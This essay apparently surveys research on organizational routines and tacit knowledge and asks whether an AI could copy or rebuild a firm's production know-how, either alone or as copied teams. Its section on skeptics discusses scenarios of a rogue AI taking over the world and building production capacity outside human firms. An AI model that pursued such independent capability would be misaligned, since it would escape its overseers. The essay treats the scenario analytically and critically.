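# Organizational routines: production know-how that no single learner possesses

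## What an organizational routine is and where its knowledge sits

An organizational routine is a regular, coordinated pattern of work that several members of an organization carry out together, such as collecting a city's garbage or hiring a new employee. The study of such patterns goes back at least to Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 set out to find the best way of doing each task and urged managers to see that workers used it. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea from Taylor to the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 wrote of "performance programs", fixed responses that people learn to give to familiar signals. The next milestone was *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm keeps most of its working knowledge in its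 routines, spread over many workers, and that nobody in a complex firm understands the whole.

If they are right that nobody in a factory knows how the whole factory works, it is unclear what a newcomer must learn in order to run one. The newcomer might be a rival firm, a new owner, or an artificial intelligence with a factory to build and no experienced staff. Nelson and Winter start with the smallest case, one person who is good at something.

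### Skill and tacit knowledge

Nelson and Winter define a skill as a capability for a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior that usually achieves its aim in its normal setting. Serving a tennis ball and judging which applicant to hire are both skills. Each step triggers the next, much as in a computer program, and the performer makes many small selections without noticing them. An experienced driver decides to go to work but no longer has to decide, moment by moment, to stay on the road, as a learner does.

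Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit, meaning that they can use the knowledge but cannot fully put it into words. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose example was swimming. Swimmers stay afloat largely by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, and most of them don't know they do this. Even when an instructor can list the steps, learning the list is not enough to acquire the skill. Someone could memorize a paragraph on landing an airplane in a few minutes and still be unable to land one safely.

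Nelson and Winter give three reasons why know-how can't be fully put into words. First, some performances go too fast for instruction, because gravity sets the gymnast's pace and no coach can talk that quickly. Second, some depend on causes the performer has never heard of, such as the way a swimmer's lungs help keep the body afloat, or on conditions such as air pressure and lighting that no one has noticed because they have always been in the right range. Third, words come one after another, so a text can convey the details or the pattern that connects them, but doing both at once is difficult.

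How fully knowledge can be put into words is a matter of degree. Words teach algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. In emergencies, people on the radio have talked someone with no pilot's training through a landing. For Nelson and Winter, the practical issue is usually whether putting a piece of knowledge into words costs too much for anyone to bother. A manual comes closest to sufficing when the work can go slowly, the setting is standard and controlled, and the job breaks into simple parts with simple connections. They also remarked that photographs, diagrams and flowcharts get around some of the limits of prose, and that such aids were improving fast. The amount of tacit knowledge in a factory therefore depends partly on the tools people have for recording what goes on there. Better tools should reduce it, but how far is an empirical question that their argument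 leaves open.

Nelson and Winter conclude that the scope of a skill is ambiguous until somebody tries it in a new setting, and that its owner often can't say beforehand what it depended on. For example, an American who has just landed in London has the motor skills and traffic sense for driving, but the cues are on the opposite side from where they were at home, so it is unclear whether this person knows how to drive there.

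### Repertoires, messages and dialect

Nelson and Winter define a member of an organization as a person or small unit that can get something done without anyone else having to act at the same time. A member's repertoire is the set of tasks the member could perform in the right surroundings, and it typically includes much more than the job requires. A lathe operator may also be able to drive a truck and cook breakfast to order, but colleagues may never find out because work at the plant involves neither.

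Knowing a job therefore means knowing when to do each task as well as how. Members decide when to act by responding to messages, a term Nelson and Winter use broadly. A direct order is a message, and so is a remark that the paint store is running low, if it reaches the person who fills the store. Whistles, glances, gauges, invoices and the clock also count. On an assembly line, the half-built car is itself a message, because its arrival makes the next operation possible and signals that it is due. The worker upstream sends this message just by doing a job, and the worker downstream has to see what the result requires.

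Understanding these messages requires local knowledge. Only an insider knows what has to happen at about ten o'clock on the last working day of the month, even though anyone can read the clock. Instructions in seemingly plain English often leave out where things are and who people are, because everyone there already knows. Ordinary words also take on local meanings, so "promptly" or "too hot" may mean something definite in one shop and something else in the next. Nelson and Winter call the result a dialect. New recruits know the language of the surrounding society but have to learn the dialect on the job.

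When an organization is operating routinely, its members interpret and act on signals, starting with orders, deliveries and the time of day. Each action changes something in another member's surroundings, and that change serves as a further signal. Whether members are willing to respond as the routine requires is a separate question, which Nelson and Winter discuss in terms of a truce between people with different interests.

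This picture explains why they deny that ingredients and a recipe are enough to produce something. The ingredients are the people with their repertoires, the machines and the materials. The recipe is the engineer's part, which covers the technical principles, the subtasks and their order. Production also requires coordination. Suppose a hundred workers could each do any of ten things at a given moment. They could combine their efforts in 10^100 ways, nearly all of them useless. A recipe rules out most of these, but engineers write recipes in terms of subtasks and generally do not specify who will act on whose signal or how they will recognize it. In a working plant, the members select among the remaining combinations through their shared understanding of the messages. Blueprints are still useful, mainly as a reference when the routine breaks down.

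Nelson and Winter later put the same division in different terms. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, which they co-wrote, Becker, Lazaric and colleagues (2005) separate a routine's "physical" technology, the recipe, from its "social" technology, the way people divide, coordinate and manage the work. The two can be only loosely linked. In one case they cite, firms in France and Germany adopted the same international quality standard, ISO 9000, but the standard did not determine who would decide what. The French firms reproduced their existing lines of authority, while in Germany adoption strengthened the autonomy of skilled workers.

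### Remembering by doing

Nelson and Winter write that organizations "remember by doing", meaning that they store a routine mainly by exercising it. As the routine runs, each member keeps their own job in memory by performing it. No one has to know anyone else's job or write the whole routine down. Even where written records could serve, doing is often cheaper, because the firm produces goods while its members refresh their memories.

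Organizations remember routines by performing them, which works less well for rare tasks. Skills fade without practice, so a task that comes up every year or two will not go as smoothly as one done every working day. Firms can hold drills or keep standby crews for rare events, but drills cost money and produce no output, and people practice differently when they know it is practice. A larger organization can carry out a more complicated performance at any one time because it can divide the work among more people. Size is less help in doing many different things at different times, since each member would have to remember tasks and signals that hardly ever occur.

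Nelson and Winter see "substantial truth" in reducing what an organization knows to what its members know. The members remember the skills, the dialect and, above all, the associations that link each message to the performance it calls for. But Nelson and Winter do not accept a full reduction, and they use the example of a crane to explain why.

When a worker guiding a crane load into place sees that it hangs slightly too high, the worker makes the hand signal for "down a little more," and the crane operator lowers the hook by about the right amount. If an operator who has never seen the signal takes over, the worker on the ground can still judge the gap and make the gesture, but both skills are useless because their value depended on what the first operator knew. A printed chart of signals would teach the new operator what the gesture means, but the two would have to work together to learn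 how far "a little" is with a particular load. Nelson and Winter argue that fully reducing an organization's memory to its members' individual memories overlooks how shared experience links those memories.

Nelson and Winter name two other things that lie outside the members' heads. One is the files, manuals, message boards and computer records that the organization maintains as part of its routines. The other is the physical plant. Equipment stays in place from day to day, and people's knowledge is fitted to it. A fire therefore destroys information as well as property, because the survivors, though they remember everything, have lost the surroundings in which their knowledge made sense. In a footnote, Nelson and Winter consider counting machines, parts bins and areas of the floor as members of the organization. They observe that a complex machine may hold something very like tacit knowledge,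 since it gets the job done and nobody can explain how.

In the crane example, each half of the exchange sits in somebody's head, and a single learner who acquired both halves, matched to each other, would have the whole of it. But the example shows that halves collected separately, from people who have never worked together, can't be expected to fit. The stronger claim, that nobody knows the whole of a complex organization, rests on other grounds. The routine runs without anyone knowing the whole, and nobody could know it, because the information may far exceed what one human memory can hold and much of it is tacit knowledge held by other people. This memory limit would not automatically carry over to a learner with a much larger memory, but the need for the halves to match would still apply. Nelson and Winter did not measure the memory limit or the need for matching halves. They reason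 from everyday observation, and they say openly that they chose their examples to offset the biases of standard economics. They also had in mind large organizations that turn out visibly the same goods or services over long periods, and they admit that research laboratories and consulting firms do not fit this description well.

Later work supplied better cases. Winter (2001), in *Toward an Evolutionary Theory of Production*, considers an airliner's cockpit crew and an open-heart surgical team. The more the roles differ, he argues, the clearer it is that no individual knows what the group knows, and that only another experienced group with the same specialties could match it. People who practice together improve together, much as one person improves at a solo skill, except that the cues travel between people rather than along one person's nerves. Winter also draws on Julian Orr's study of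 the technicians who repaired Xerox copiers. They could rely on the company's manuals or their own habits for common faults, but for unusual ones they relied on stories they told each other about how the machines behaved. Only the technicians as a community held all of that knowledge. The people who wrote the manuals did not understand the work, and managers seemed not to realize that keeping the customer happy was a difficult part of the job in its own right. Orr closely observed a single trade without experimental control, a limitation Winter acknowledges in such studies generally. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have recovered the technicians' know-how from the company's documents.

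Routines can also preserve steps whose purpose almost nobody remembers. *The Concept of a Routine* (Hodgson, 2004) retells a story about an efficiency expert who was studying film of motorized gun crews in the Second World War. The crews stopped for three seconds just before firing, and the expert could not work out why. An old soldier who was watching recognized the pause from the days when horses pulled the guns and somebody had to hold the horses. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a problem with trying to learn a routine by filming it. The film showed the pause but not that it no longer mattered, and the crews could not have told the expert either.

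Hodgson's more basic objection is that Nelson and Winter use "routine" for both the repeated behavior and the stored ability to produce it. If the routine is the behavior, then in a firm that works from nine to five it vanishes every evening and reappears, unexplained, every morning. He would keep the word for the ability, and he says that Nelson and Winter have since moved in that direction. Usage in the field remains mixed, and writers can still call the pattern of work the routine if they distinguish it from the ability behind it. An observer can see the pattern, but a newcomer has to acquire the ability, which Hodgson locates in a structured group of people whose habits trigger each other, each person's action cueing the next.

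### The book of blueprints

The theory that Nelson and Winter were arguing against has a very different place for knowledge, or rather hardly any place at all. Its central device is the production function, which gives the output a firm can get from any combination of inputs. Winter traces its history. In 1894 the economist Philip Wicksteed wrote the product as a function of the factors of production, P = f(a, b, c, ...), and saw nothing in this that needed explaining. By 1939 Sune Carlson was defining the function as the maximum output obtainable from given inputs "at the existing state of technical knowledge". That raised the issue of what such a state of knowledge might be. After the Second World War, economists settled on an abstract answer, the production set. Let x be a list of inputs and q an amount of output. The production set Y contains every pair (x, q) such that the firm knows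 how to make q from x. The production function then follows:

f(x) = the largest q for which (x, q) is in Y.

Given input prices w and an output price p, the textbook firm chooses the pair of inputs x and output q in Y that maximizes profit, pq − wx. In this model, Y is like a book of blueprints. The firm can read every blueprint and can use any of them by buying the listed inputs. A new firm with the same book is in the same position as one that has been in business for fifty years.

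The set Y records what the firm can do, but not who can do it or whether they have ever worked together. Winter adds that the set draws too sharp a line. Any pair outside Y counts as technically impossible, but there are many things real firms have not done and might manage if they tried, because much practical knowledge is knowing how to go about solving a new problem. In Nelson and Winter's alternative, a firm's existing routines give it a short and peculiar menu of options, which it cannot exchange for a better one just by wanting to.

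Economists developed the production function to explain prices and the division of income, and for those purposes it may not matter much where a firm keeps its know-how. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, harshly criticizes the standard theory of the firm but credits mainstream economics with real insight into how self-interested people interact. He also reports, without much surprise, that the evolutionary approach has influenced management research more than economics. The blueprint picture, however, assumes away most of the difficulty of starting production.

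### Routines that change in use

The 1982 account emphasizes stability. Members repeat what they did before, largely without thinking, and this is how the organization remembers. Researchers who watched people at work found more than repetition. *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) argued that routines produce change as well as stability, and distinguished two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea people have in mind when they speak of "how we hire". The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. The two depend on each other, because people need the general idea to recognize and repeat the pattern, and the routine only happens when people perform it.

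Performances of a routine vary because circumstances are never quite the same, and some of the variations persist. Feldman and colleagues describe several kinds of effort that go into repeating a routine. People repair it when it goes wrong, may expand it when it opens up a new possibility, and try to do better when the results disappoint them. Even filing a document in triplicate, a procedure with seven clearly defined steps, turned out to need judgment. The office workers improvised, then made sure the paperwork looked as if they had followed the steps.

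This contradicts Nelson and Winter less than the rhetoric on either side might suggest. Their 1982 book already describes routines mutating whenever a key employee leaves and a successor has to piece the job together. By 2005 they were saying, with Becker and colleagues, that many routines are almost always in flux and that the people who carry them out are one source of the change. They still distinguished variation within a routine from change in the routine itself. A restaurant kitchen that cooks different dishes each night to fill customers' orders, for example, has not changed its routine.

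The account now attributes more skill to ordinary repetition. If people constantly repair the work as they go, the skill behind a routine includes knowing how to put it right. A faithful record of one good day at the plant would leave out most of that knowledge, and official procedures would leave out even more. Managers can choose the broad outline of a routine and enforce parts of it, but Becker and colleagues insist that the routine consists of what people actually do, and that this produces the results, rather than the behavior managers would like to see.

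## The case that an AI would have to rebuild the organization

If a factory's know-how sits in the joint work of its staff, a newcomer can be extremely intelligent and still be unable to run the factory. For an AI that wants to produce something without help from the firms that already make it, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Much of the knowledge needed to make complex goods exists only in running organizations, in the skills of their members and the way those skills fit together.
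2. Copying this knowledge well takes a working example of the routine and the cooperation of the people who perform it.
3. An AI that starts outside the firm has neither.
4. It must therefore relearn the knowledge, which it can do only by running a real organization and correcting what goes wrong.
5. Relearning of this kind takes an AI about as long as it takes people.

The conclusion is that the AI would have to rebuild the organization, and that its intelligence would not make this much faster. Without the last premise, it follows only that the AI must rebuild, which could take ten years or ten weeks.

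### Copying with a template

Economists traditionally assumed that a firm can double its output by doubling its inputs. F. H. Hahn wrote in 1949 that two identical entrepreneurs with identical plants and identical labor forces will together make twice as much as one of them. Nelson and Winter allow that this may be true by definition, but they doubt that real firms come close to it. When a firm builds a second plant, it copies a routine it already runs, a process they call replication and describe as costly and time-consuming. In their view, making a close copy is harder than keeping the first plant running, which firms don't always manage to do.

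Nelson and Winter illustrate the difficulty with something Polanyi saw in Hungary. A new imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs went a whole year without producing a single flawless one, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. Polanyi, a chemist before he was a philosopher, knew the industry. According to Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, he made a critical contribution to the patent on the krypton lamp. The very short passage that Nelson and Winter quote does not explain what was wrong. Perhaps the operators lacked a knack that the Germans had, or perhaps the glass was different. Either way, having the right machine was not enough, and somebody in Hungary had to find out what else was needed.

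A firm that already runs the routine is better placed because it can consult the original, which Nelson and Winter call a template. Nobody needs to understand the whole plant or write an account of it. For each job that depends on knowledge found nowhere else, the firm can have the new plant's worker watch or train under the person who does the job now. Or it can move the experienced worker to the new plant and leave a trained successor behind. If each copy is accurate enough, the new jobs will fit together because the old ones did. In the case of the crane, the firm would copy both halves of the exchange from two people who already work together.

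The existing firm also has a cost advantage. A plant full of experienced people can spare a few with little loss, since it routinely covers for absences, and those few can save the new plant a great deal of learning. The old personnel department can hire for the new site, which avoids the early mistakes an inexperienced department would make. The copy will still be imperfect, partly because some experts teach badly or would rather not teach, but the new plant only has to work about as well as the old one and can differ in detail. Replication can also be a poor investment if it takes skilled people away from the old plant during a short boom.

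In a theoretical essay, *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, Grandinetti (2022) argues that copying is most exact when a firm does it repeatedly, with a template and staff who specialize in planning the copies. He thinks franchising can do equally well. A franchisee is a separate business that gets access to the template by contract, so outsiders can have a template if its owner agrees. The third premise therefore holds only for an AI that cannot get such an agreement.

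### Copying from outside

Nelson and Winter use "imitation" to mean copying by a firm whose people can't see inside the original plant. When something goes wrong with the copy, the imitator can't check how the original works. It has to solve many detailed problems itself, so its version will differ from the original in many places.

How much this matters varies enormously. If a product is a new combination of standard components, a competitor can take one apart and work out how to make it, and sometimes a vague rumor about the product is enough. At the other extreme, a routine may involve so much tacit knowledge that even its owner struggles to copy it. In between, imitators copy what they can and work out the rest. They try to hire the employees whom the owner would have sent to start a second plant. Knowing that a problem has a solution also encourages them to persist. They are trying to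 make money, so differences from the original that cost little don't matter.

An AI with money could hire experienced staff too, so it would not have to start from nothing. But Grandinetti considers their memories a weaker store of knowledge than a template, and people hired from different firms will not have learned to work with each other. The management scholars Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, give another reason to doubt that hiring is enough. If a firm's knowledge were only in its employees' heads, they reason, the firm could change what it is able to do just by replacing employees, which we know it can't. They conclude that the knowledge also lies in the principles by which members cooperate. This is a fair point about ordinary turnover, in which most staff stay and teach newcomers the old ways, but it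 applies less to an employer that hires a whole working team at once.

*Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* (1996) criticizes Kogut and Zander for trying to explain why firms exist from a theory of organizational knowledge. The argument about AI needs only the claim that such knowledge is hard to move, so it does not depend on that explanation. Some evidence for the claim comes from Kogut and Zander's *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (2003, first published in 1993), which used questionnaires to collect 82 cases in which companies transferred the ability to manufacture a product to another country. The cases covered 35 major Swedish innovations. The harder a technology was to write down or teach, the more likely the company was to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than license it to another firm. The data cover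 where companies chose to send their know-how, so they show only indirectly how outsiders would have fared with it.

Kogut and Zander also cite David Teece's 1977 study of 27 projects, in which transferring the technology made up 2 to 59 percent of total costs. An outsider without the owner's help would presumably pay more, although the low end of the range suggests that some know-how is easy to pass on.

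Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, found that how easily people could write down and teach know-how affected how fast it moved within the firm. The time competitors took to imitate the product depended instead on how far they already shared knowledge of the manufacturing process and how continuously the innovator kept improving the product or process. This suggests that tacit knowledge alone is weaker protection than the argument assumes. An AI that had absorbed an industry's common knowledge would start as a well-informed competitor, at least where that knowledge is in writing, but it would have most trouble catching up with firms that keep improving.

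### What skeptics about AI argue

*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in his newsletter Understanding AI, argues for most of the premises. The essay responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2014 that AI might surpass people at almost every mental task and take over the world. Lee thinks chess has misled people about this. A chess player can see everything relevant on the board, so more computing power and better algorithms always help. But inventing a technology or running an organization depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one subject is little use in another. Rocket companies know about rockets and chip companies about chips. Militaries and defense contractors know how to make weapons, and they are unlikely to teach a rogue AI that is trying to build a robot army.

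In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee added that important information is scattered in little pieces throughout an organization, and that workers could not put some of it into words. An AI could try asking employees, but Lee expects that a company would notice a stranger asking oddly specific questions and tell its employees to stop answering.

Lee draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge it required was scattered among millions of people. Hayek was mainly concerned with what each person knows about local circumstances. An interviewer could collect at least the part of this knowledge that people can put into words. Nelson and Winter make a stronger claim, that some of what a firm can do depends on how its members' knowledge fits together. Lee's case would be harder to answer if he had started from their claim.

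The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is removing the obstacle Hayek described. In one example, a café manager puts effort into learning what the neighborhood likes. Their model implies that the manager should also own the store and ovens as long as only the manager can hold this knowledge, because ownership rewards the effort. If AI can extract the knowledge from sales data, transcripts and recordings of experts at work, headquarters can hold it too, and central control becomes more attractive. This seriously challenges the first premise, since it suggests that less and less knowledge will exist only in running organizations. But it helps insiders first, because they already have the data. Walmart can learn from its own sales records, whereas an AI outside the company would need to obtain them.

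The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also appeal briefly to organizational knowledge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they observe that much of what organizations know is tacit and unwritten. Developers may therefore have to repeatedly test and improve AI applications separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organization. Their main argument is that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years to produce clear productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, organization and hiring around it. They restate the thesis in a later guide on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, many causal steps after advances in capability.

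An AI that set up a new firm would have no old habits to change, so the argument from slow adoption applies to it much less. It would still lack the tacit knowledge and still face the limits on experiments that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AlphaZero learned games by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle, because safety limited how much driving developers could add in each round.

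Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things that people cannot do on their own (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). One of his examples was kaizen, a Japanese system in which factory workers help to improve production. Nobody can teach every worker on the line everything that goes into making a car, so managers have to bet on what each most needs to know. He also said that digital systems cut off from people are not useful, because they have no part in production.

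Weyl's view of where a firm's abilities lie is close to Nelson and Winter's, but he is mainly interested in how to design AI and institutions so that people can act together. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and Its Social* (2025), he started a later lecture from the idea that groups depend on what their members understand others to believe. This somewhat supports the first premise but has little bearing on whether an outsider could copy a firm's routines.

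### How fast an AI could relearn

The weakest premise is that relearning would take an AI about as long as it takes people. Lee supports it with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. Lee grants that a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket much sooner than a human team. But somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and he sees limited room for AI to speed that up.

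But a better designer may need fewer tests. When Lee raised the problem in an interview, Bostrom replied that a superintelligent AI could look through many possible designs and choose one that would work even if some of its measurements were off. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. In the discussion with his readers, Lee argued that simulations rest on simplifying assumptions that only physical tests can check, and that a supplier might provide a part that does not match its specification. One reader replied that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, without watching prototypes collapse. Lee is probably right that some testing will always be necessary, but the number of tests could be far below 1,600.

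Bostrom's reply also applies to factories, because an imitator does not need an exact copy. An AI could choose a production method that wastes more material but is simple enough to write down, so it would have less tacit knowledge to relearn. It is unclear how often such a method would exist for an advanced product, or whether a product made that way could compete on price.

Teece's findings also count against a fixed speed. Transfers cost less when the recipient had more experience, so the effort required depends partly on who is learning. The lamp-bulb machine is also weaker evidence for the skeptics than it first appears. Blowing a bulb is quick, so the operators in Hungary had time for many attempts in a year. If their difficulty was working out what to change, an AI that kept a careful record of every attempt might have found the answer in weeks. But if they had to wait months for each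 new batch of glass, an AI would have had to wait too.

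## The case that copies of one AI could replace the team

Nelson and Winter point out that a factory's know-how may exceed what any one person can remember, which suggests that routines are partly a workaround for human limits. A firm divides the work among hundreds of people because the whole may be too complex for any chief engineer to direct.

The limit on memory causes other problems. A firm can divide attention to detail among its members, but Nelson and Winter point out that it can't divide the job of seeing how the details fit together. Organizations therefore cope badly with surprises. An organization without the right routine may do nothing, whereas a person without the right skill will do something clumsy. Improvements are risky too, because a change that looks obviously good to one member can cause trouble elsewhere, and nobody understands the whole system well enough to check.

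An AI with a much larger memory might escape these problems. It would also have less trouble with rare tasks, which people forget between occasions. A firm that needed a job done every two years could save the program that last did it and start it again, although the program's knowledge of the plant would be two years old.

People who take this view disagree about how much of the team structure would remain. Some expect AI workers to keep separate jobs, though a firm with one good team could make a hundred copies of it. Others expect something closer to a single mind that runs the whole firm.

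### What copying does to the old obstacles

Nelson and Winter list several things that can go wrong at a second plant even when the firm has a template and spends freely. They had human workers in mind. If each worker were instead a trained program, its owner could duplicate it together with its memory.

Some employees at the old plant have complex, largely tacit skills that took them years to acquire, and their successors may need years as well. If the worker is software, the firm pays for that training only once, because it can copy the trained worker. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of such workers, called "ems", which are computer emulations of particular human brains and keep those people's mental habits. Employers train one em and then make many copies, so training costs little per worker. They want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary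 very little, presumably because they can copy the best trainee. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument about AI. If the cost is spread over thousands of copies, it makes sense to give a worker the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field and a close knowledge of every system the company uses.

Some employees are good at their jobs but bad at teaching them. Copying a program requires no teaching, so nobody has to be able to explain the knowledge it contains. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, the economist Eduard Talamàs (2026) uses the term "machine tacit knowledge" for knowledge in a form that machines can use but people can't read. Tacit knowledge is usually hard to transfer, but this kind can be copied as easily as a file. That is probably the best argument that copies of one AI could replace the team.

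Some people don't want to pass on what they know, perhaps because the firm would find out how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take. A program's owner can copy it, shortcuts included, without its cooperation. But if the program first has to learn the job from people, they have the same reasons to hold back, and also the worry that it will replace them.

AI workers also may not always do what the firm wants, since agents can have conflicts of their own. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. On that account, selection has to produce devotion to the group, and being a copy does not guarantee it. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that ordinary property rights, contracts and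 trade would achieve most of the same coordination cheaply. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before anyone made them.

Personal relationships are another obstacle. The old plant runs partly because of who gets along with whom, and Nelson and Winter doubt that a personnel department could find a matching set of strangers who would keep the same truce. Duplicating the whole team solves this problem within the team, because each member of the new team has a record of working with the others. It doesn't duplicate relationships with outsiders, since a supplier who does favors for one buyer may not do them for two.

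Finally, a new plant takes experienced people from the old one, which can least spare them during a boom. Copying a program leaves the original running, so the firm needs more computing power but doesn't have to take anyone off the job.

### A trained team and ten new recruits

How much this saves depends on what the firm copies. Take an office that plans production for a furniture factory. It has ten roles, among them forecasting sales, buying timber, scheduling the machines and arranging deliveries, and all the work happens on screens. Researchers have begun to try out companies run by AI agents, but the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Each role takes 1,000 hours of practice to learn. Each pair of roles also needs 20 hours of joint work to settle what their messages mean. Ten roles make 45 pairs, and joint work takes up the time of both members, so the first team needs

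10 × 1,000 + 45 × 20 × 2 = 11,800 hours.

Now the firm wants a hundred such offices. It could start ten copies of the base model (the model as its developer released it) in each office and give every copy a job title. The copies would be quick and very well read. But none would have learned that when this firm's timber buyer says "confirmed", it means the sawmill has promised the wood, not that the wood is on a truck. Each office would have to go through the full 11,800 hours, for a total of 1.18 million hours.

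The firm could instead train a specialist for each of the ten roles separately, then put copies of them together in each office. That saves nearly all the individual practice, but the specialists have never worked with each other, which is the same problem as joining halves from two different cranes. Every office still needs 1,800 hours to work out its signals, bringing the total to 190,000 hours.

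The firm could instead train one team together and copy the whole team. It then spends the 11,800 hours only once, which comes to 118 hours per office, plus whatever time each office needs to learn about its own factory. Because the halves of the team trained together, their knowledge matches, which the first account of routines still requires even for a learner with a large memory.

The firm would have to copy more than the model. Some of what the team learned may be in additional training, but much of it may be in notes, message histories and records of past orders that the members consult as they work. Some of those records would be wrong in the new place. For example, the copied buyer would have a record of ordering oak that is on its way to another factory. Someone would have to separate the lessons that still apply from the details that don't, which is harder if the team keeps them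 in a form nobody can read.

Hanson and Patel both think the whole team is the right thing to copy. In the economy Hanson describes, firms usually copy entire teams. In markets for common kinds of work, a team's members start together, socialize mostly with each other, and end or retire together. Patel imagines assigning a thousand copies of a proven group, such as SpaceX's early staff, to a thousand projects.

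Copying whole teams would change competition between firms. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market, and answers that they are made of people, whom nobody can copy. Hanson expects firms with productive teams to displace weaker ones much faster once they can copy those teams. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discusses the passage on Econlib, rejects most of the forecasts in Hanson's book but agrees with this one.

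Companies that build AI still depend on human teams. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), their research programs rely on trust, institutional knowledge and people who work together, so constant movement between labs harms them. A company that kept a copy of an AI team couldn't lose the team to a rival's hiring, though the rival might steal a copy.

### Running the firm as one mind

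Hanson's ems have human brains and therefore human limits. His firms still have managers and teams, with more specific job roles than ours. Patel imagines a firm less like today's, in which copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" learns from everything they see, sends out new specialized versions and absorbs what those learn. Patel expects such a firm to preserve and share all its tacit knowledge. He also expects that nobody in it would pursue private aims at the firm's expense, although he adds in a note that shareholders would find it even harder than now to monitor its leadership. He is 25 percent confident that the essay roughly describes the future.

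Some evidence suggests that AI can supply part of what a colleague does. HKU's *The New Logic of Teams* (2026) describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which 776 professionals worked on real product problems. They worked either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one person from the commercial side, and some in each group had AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. But thinking up a product is mostly a one-off task and involves little of the repeated signaling that makes a routine hard to copy, so the result is better evidence about expertise than about coordination.

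Patel's picture runs against Hayek's case against central planning. Besides their claim that AI can move local knowledge to headquarters, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a separate argument about what headquarters can do with it. Even if every local manager wrote everything down, a human head office couldn't read it all and act in time. In their model there are N local managers, each with one asset such as a café, and headquarters can process only K of the assets. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of that value, before any such multiplication, that the manager could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to create more value when

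λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only two cafés, the condition holds only if coordination makes extra effort more than six times as valuable. If it can keep track of all ten, a factor of about 1.25 is enough. Centralization may be worthwhile at lower values too, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the model, AI raises K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that by 2025 an AI model could take in hundreds of pages at once, in some cases a couple of thousand, and look up other records as needed.

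Their oldest example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields. In the 1980s, software at its headquarters worked out when each store should mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said a manager's job was to execute the plan, not to make it. This is a striking example of central control, but people in the stores still did the baking, and baking cookies in standard shops is close to the ideal case for written instructions.

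Talamàs gives a more general reason to expect firms to change. Individuals hold knowledge that they can't write down, and firms organize themselves to make the best use of it within those people's limited hours. If AI can acquire that knowledge and run at any scale, this way of organizing loses much of its purpose.

The weak point in Patel's account is merging. Programs are simple to copy, but the claim that thousands of copies can combine what they have learned separately needs much more support. He suggests they could do this through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the model itself. Written summaries leave things out. Patel also suggests in a note that firms might want copies to communicate in a compressed form, because compression forces them to work out what matters. That may be right, but it fits badly with his claim that nothing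 gets lost.

Limited memory is probably not the only reason people divide up work. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an artificial market, built by researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. In John's account, the agents gradually develop specialized roles. Human forgetfulness can't explain that, although the researchers did design a market in which specializing could pay. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that societies already have good ways to encourage cooperation and often forgo them for flexibility and specialization, so he doubts that perfectly cooperative clans of copies would change everything.

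Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, because messages take time to travel and no plan covers every situation. They also cite studies from 2025 in which groups of agents often did no better than one strong agent with good tools. Developers have since used large groups of copies on mathematics and software, but a single agent may still be the best replacement for a team of ten in some office work.

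### What the copies would lack

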